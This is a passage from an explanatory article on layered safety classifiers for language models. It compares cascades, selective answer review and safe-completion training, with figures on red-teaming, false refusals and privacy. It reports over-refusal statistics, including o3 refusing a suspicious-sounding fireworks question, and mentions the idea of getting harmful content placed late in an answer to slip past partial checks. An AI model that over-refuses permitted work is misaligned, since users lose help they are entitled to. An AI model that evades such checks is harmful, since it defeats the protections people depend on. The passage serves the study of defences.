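| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
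| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates suggest. At the earliest system's rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four vulnerabilities, so finding only two could easily be luck. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions.

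The savings are much larger, but not all of them come from the cascade. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the cost of the expensive classifier to a third.

A cascade keeps false alarms from adding up across layers because its first stage, a probe that takes little compute, can't block anything. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated, so false positives affected at most 0.05% of exchanges. But the more compute-intensive classifier runs only on escalated exchanges, and the cascade misses any harmful exchange the probe doesn't escalate. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low.

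For escalated exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the score of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks. Combining it with the Haiku classifier did better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to a lower correlation between the probe's scores and the external classifier's than between the scores of two external classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier both draw on the same exchange, so the layers are removing each other's excess error.

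### Reviewing only some of the answers

Another design checks the prompt first and reads the answer only in doubtful cases. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this with Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They used it to protect a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 harmful and 250 benign prompts.

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
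|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | – |
| Block if Jev's score is at least 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | – |
| Block from 0.9, review the answer from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% of prompts |

Raising the threshold of the prompt filter works better than selective review. At a threshold of 0.765, the filter refuses 4.0% of benign prompts, as selective review does, but answers only 4.6% of harmful ones and needs no review. Tuning all the thresholds of the review system together reduces the share of harmful prompts it answers to 3.9%, with 3.0% of prompts reviewed. This small advantage disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Both systems then answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of benign ones, and the review system that did best on the first part reviewed no prompts.

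The study may be unfair to answer review for two reasons. Jev read the answer without the prompt, so it lacked the context that Anthropic's exchange classifier uses. The scoring also penalised letting through any answer to a harmful prompt, even when the answer was harmless and letting it through was correct. In a manual check of 40 such answers, six were safe.

Jev's decisions were poor even by a fairer standard. The reviewer blocked 13 answers, but only seven contained anything harmful, according to the manual check.

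### Answers that don't require a verdict

The floor applies when a system must either block a request or answer it fully. If the system can also give a limited answer, it can send that answer to everyone in group B without having to tell benign users from harmful ones. Suppose the limited answer gives benign users 70% of what they need and harmful users 20% of what they want. If losses are counted in proportion, this is equivalent to 50 × 0.3 + 70 × 0.2 = 29 errors, compared with 50 for blocking the group. The total for all three groups falls from 70 to 49.

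OpenAI calls its version of this approach "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Safe-completion training instead scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness and multiplies the two scores, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A refusal can score above zero if it offers a useful alternative.

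Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training and many other changes. An automated grader sorted about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts by apparent intent:

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled comparison |
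|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | 10 points higher | More than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale |

The dual-use row matters most here because the text of those prompts leaves their purpose unclear. The controlled comparison is the better evidence that the training helped, since GPT-5 was also a more capable model. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a plain refusal gets the lowest score by definition, and adding safety advice or a harmless alternative is enough to raise it.

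In the controlled comparison, human reviewers who didn't have OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30% of the time. The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, safety fell slightly in the controlled comparison on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

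The main objection is that part of an answer may be enough to do harm. If the limited reply in the example gave harmful users 80% of what they wanted, it would be equivalent to 71 errors, and blocking group B would be better. Someone might also combine several limited answers. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their results don't address this. The approach is much better suited to subjects where the danger lies in operational details that most people don't need than to subjects where a single fact is dangerous.

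A system can also ask users for their purpose. Suppose it asks everyone in group B. All 50 benign users explain themselves, 30 harmful users give up or reveal their aim, and the other 40 lie convincingly. The system should then answer the 90 who gave a good explanation, which results in 40 errors instead of 50. The gain is modest for 120 extra questions, and it would shrink as people learned which explanations work.

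### Delay and privacy

A system that waits for the whole answer before checking it can't show text as the model writes it, while one that checks during writing may show harmful text before it stops. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers given the first 30% of an answer achieved about 85–95% of their full-answer score on a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful answers caught). A system could hold back the first 30%, check it, and then show the rest as the model writes it. But someone who knew about the check could try to make the model put the harmful part later in the answer. Mishra and colleagues didn't test such a system end to end, so their results don't show how much harmful text would reach users.

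Privacy limits the layers that could lower the floor most. Account history and human review both require a company to keep or read material that users may expect to remain private. Faulkner and colleagues point out that some business customers' contracts forbid the provider's staff from reading their data, or forbid the provider from storing it at all. The GPT-5.4 reviewer in their study can still be used when human review is banned, but some customers also forbid automated review.

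For those customers, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each prompt with a fingerprint, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros with added noise that makes the text hard to recover. A small neural network given the fingerprints changed the three guards' accuracy by +0.9, −0.5 and +3.1 points. Given ordinary embeddings instead, the same network raised accuracy by 14.4, 3.0 and 1.2 points. For Granite Guardian, the weakest of the three, switching to fingerprints removed nearly all of the benefit. Some of that loss may be excess error that a better network could remove, but deleting information to protect privacy can also raise the floor.
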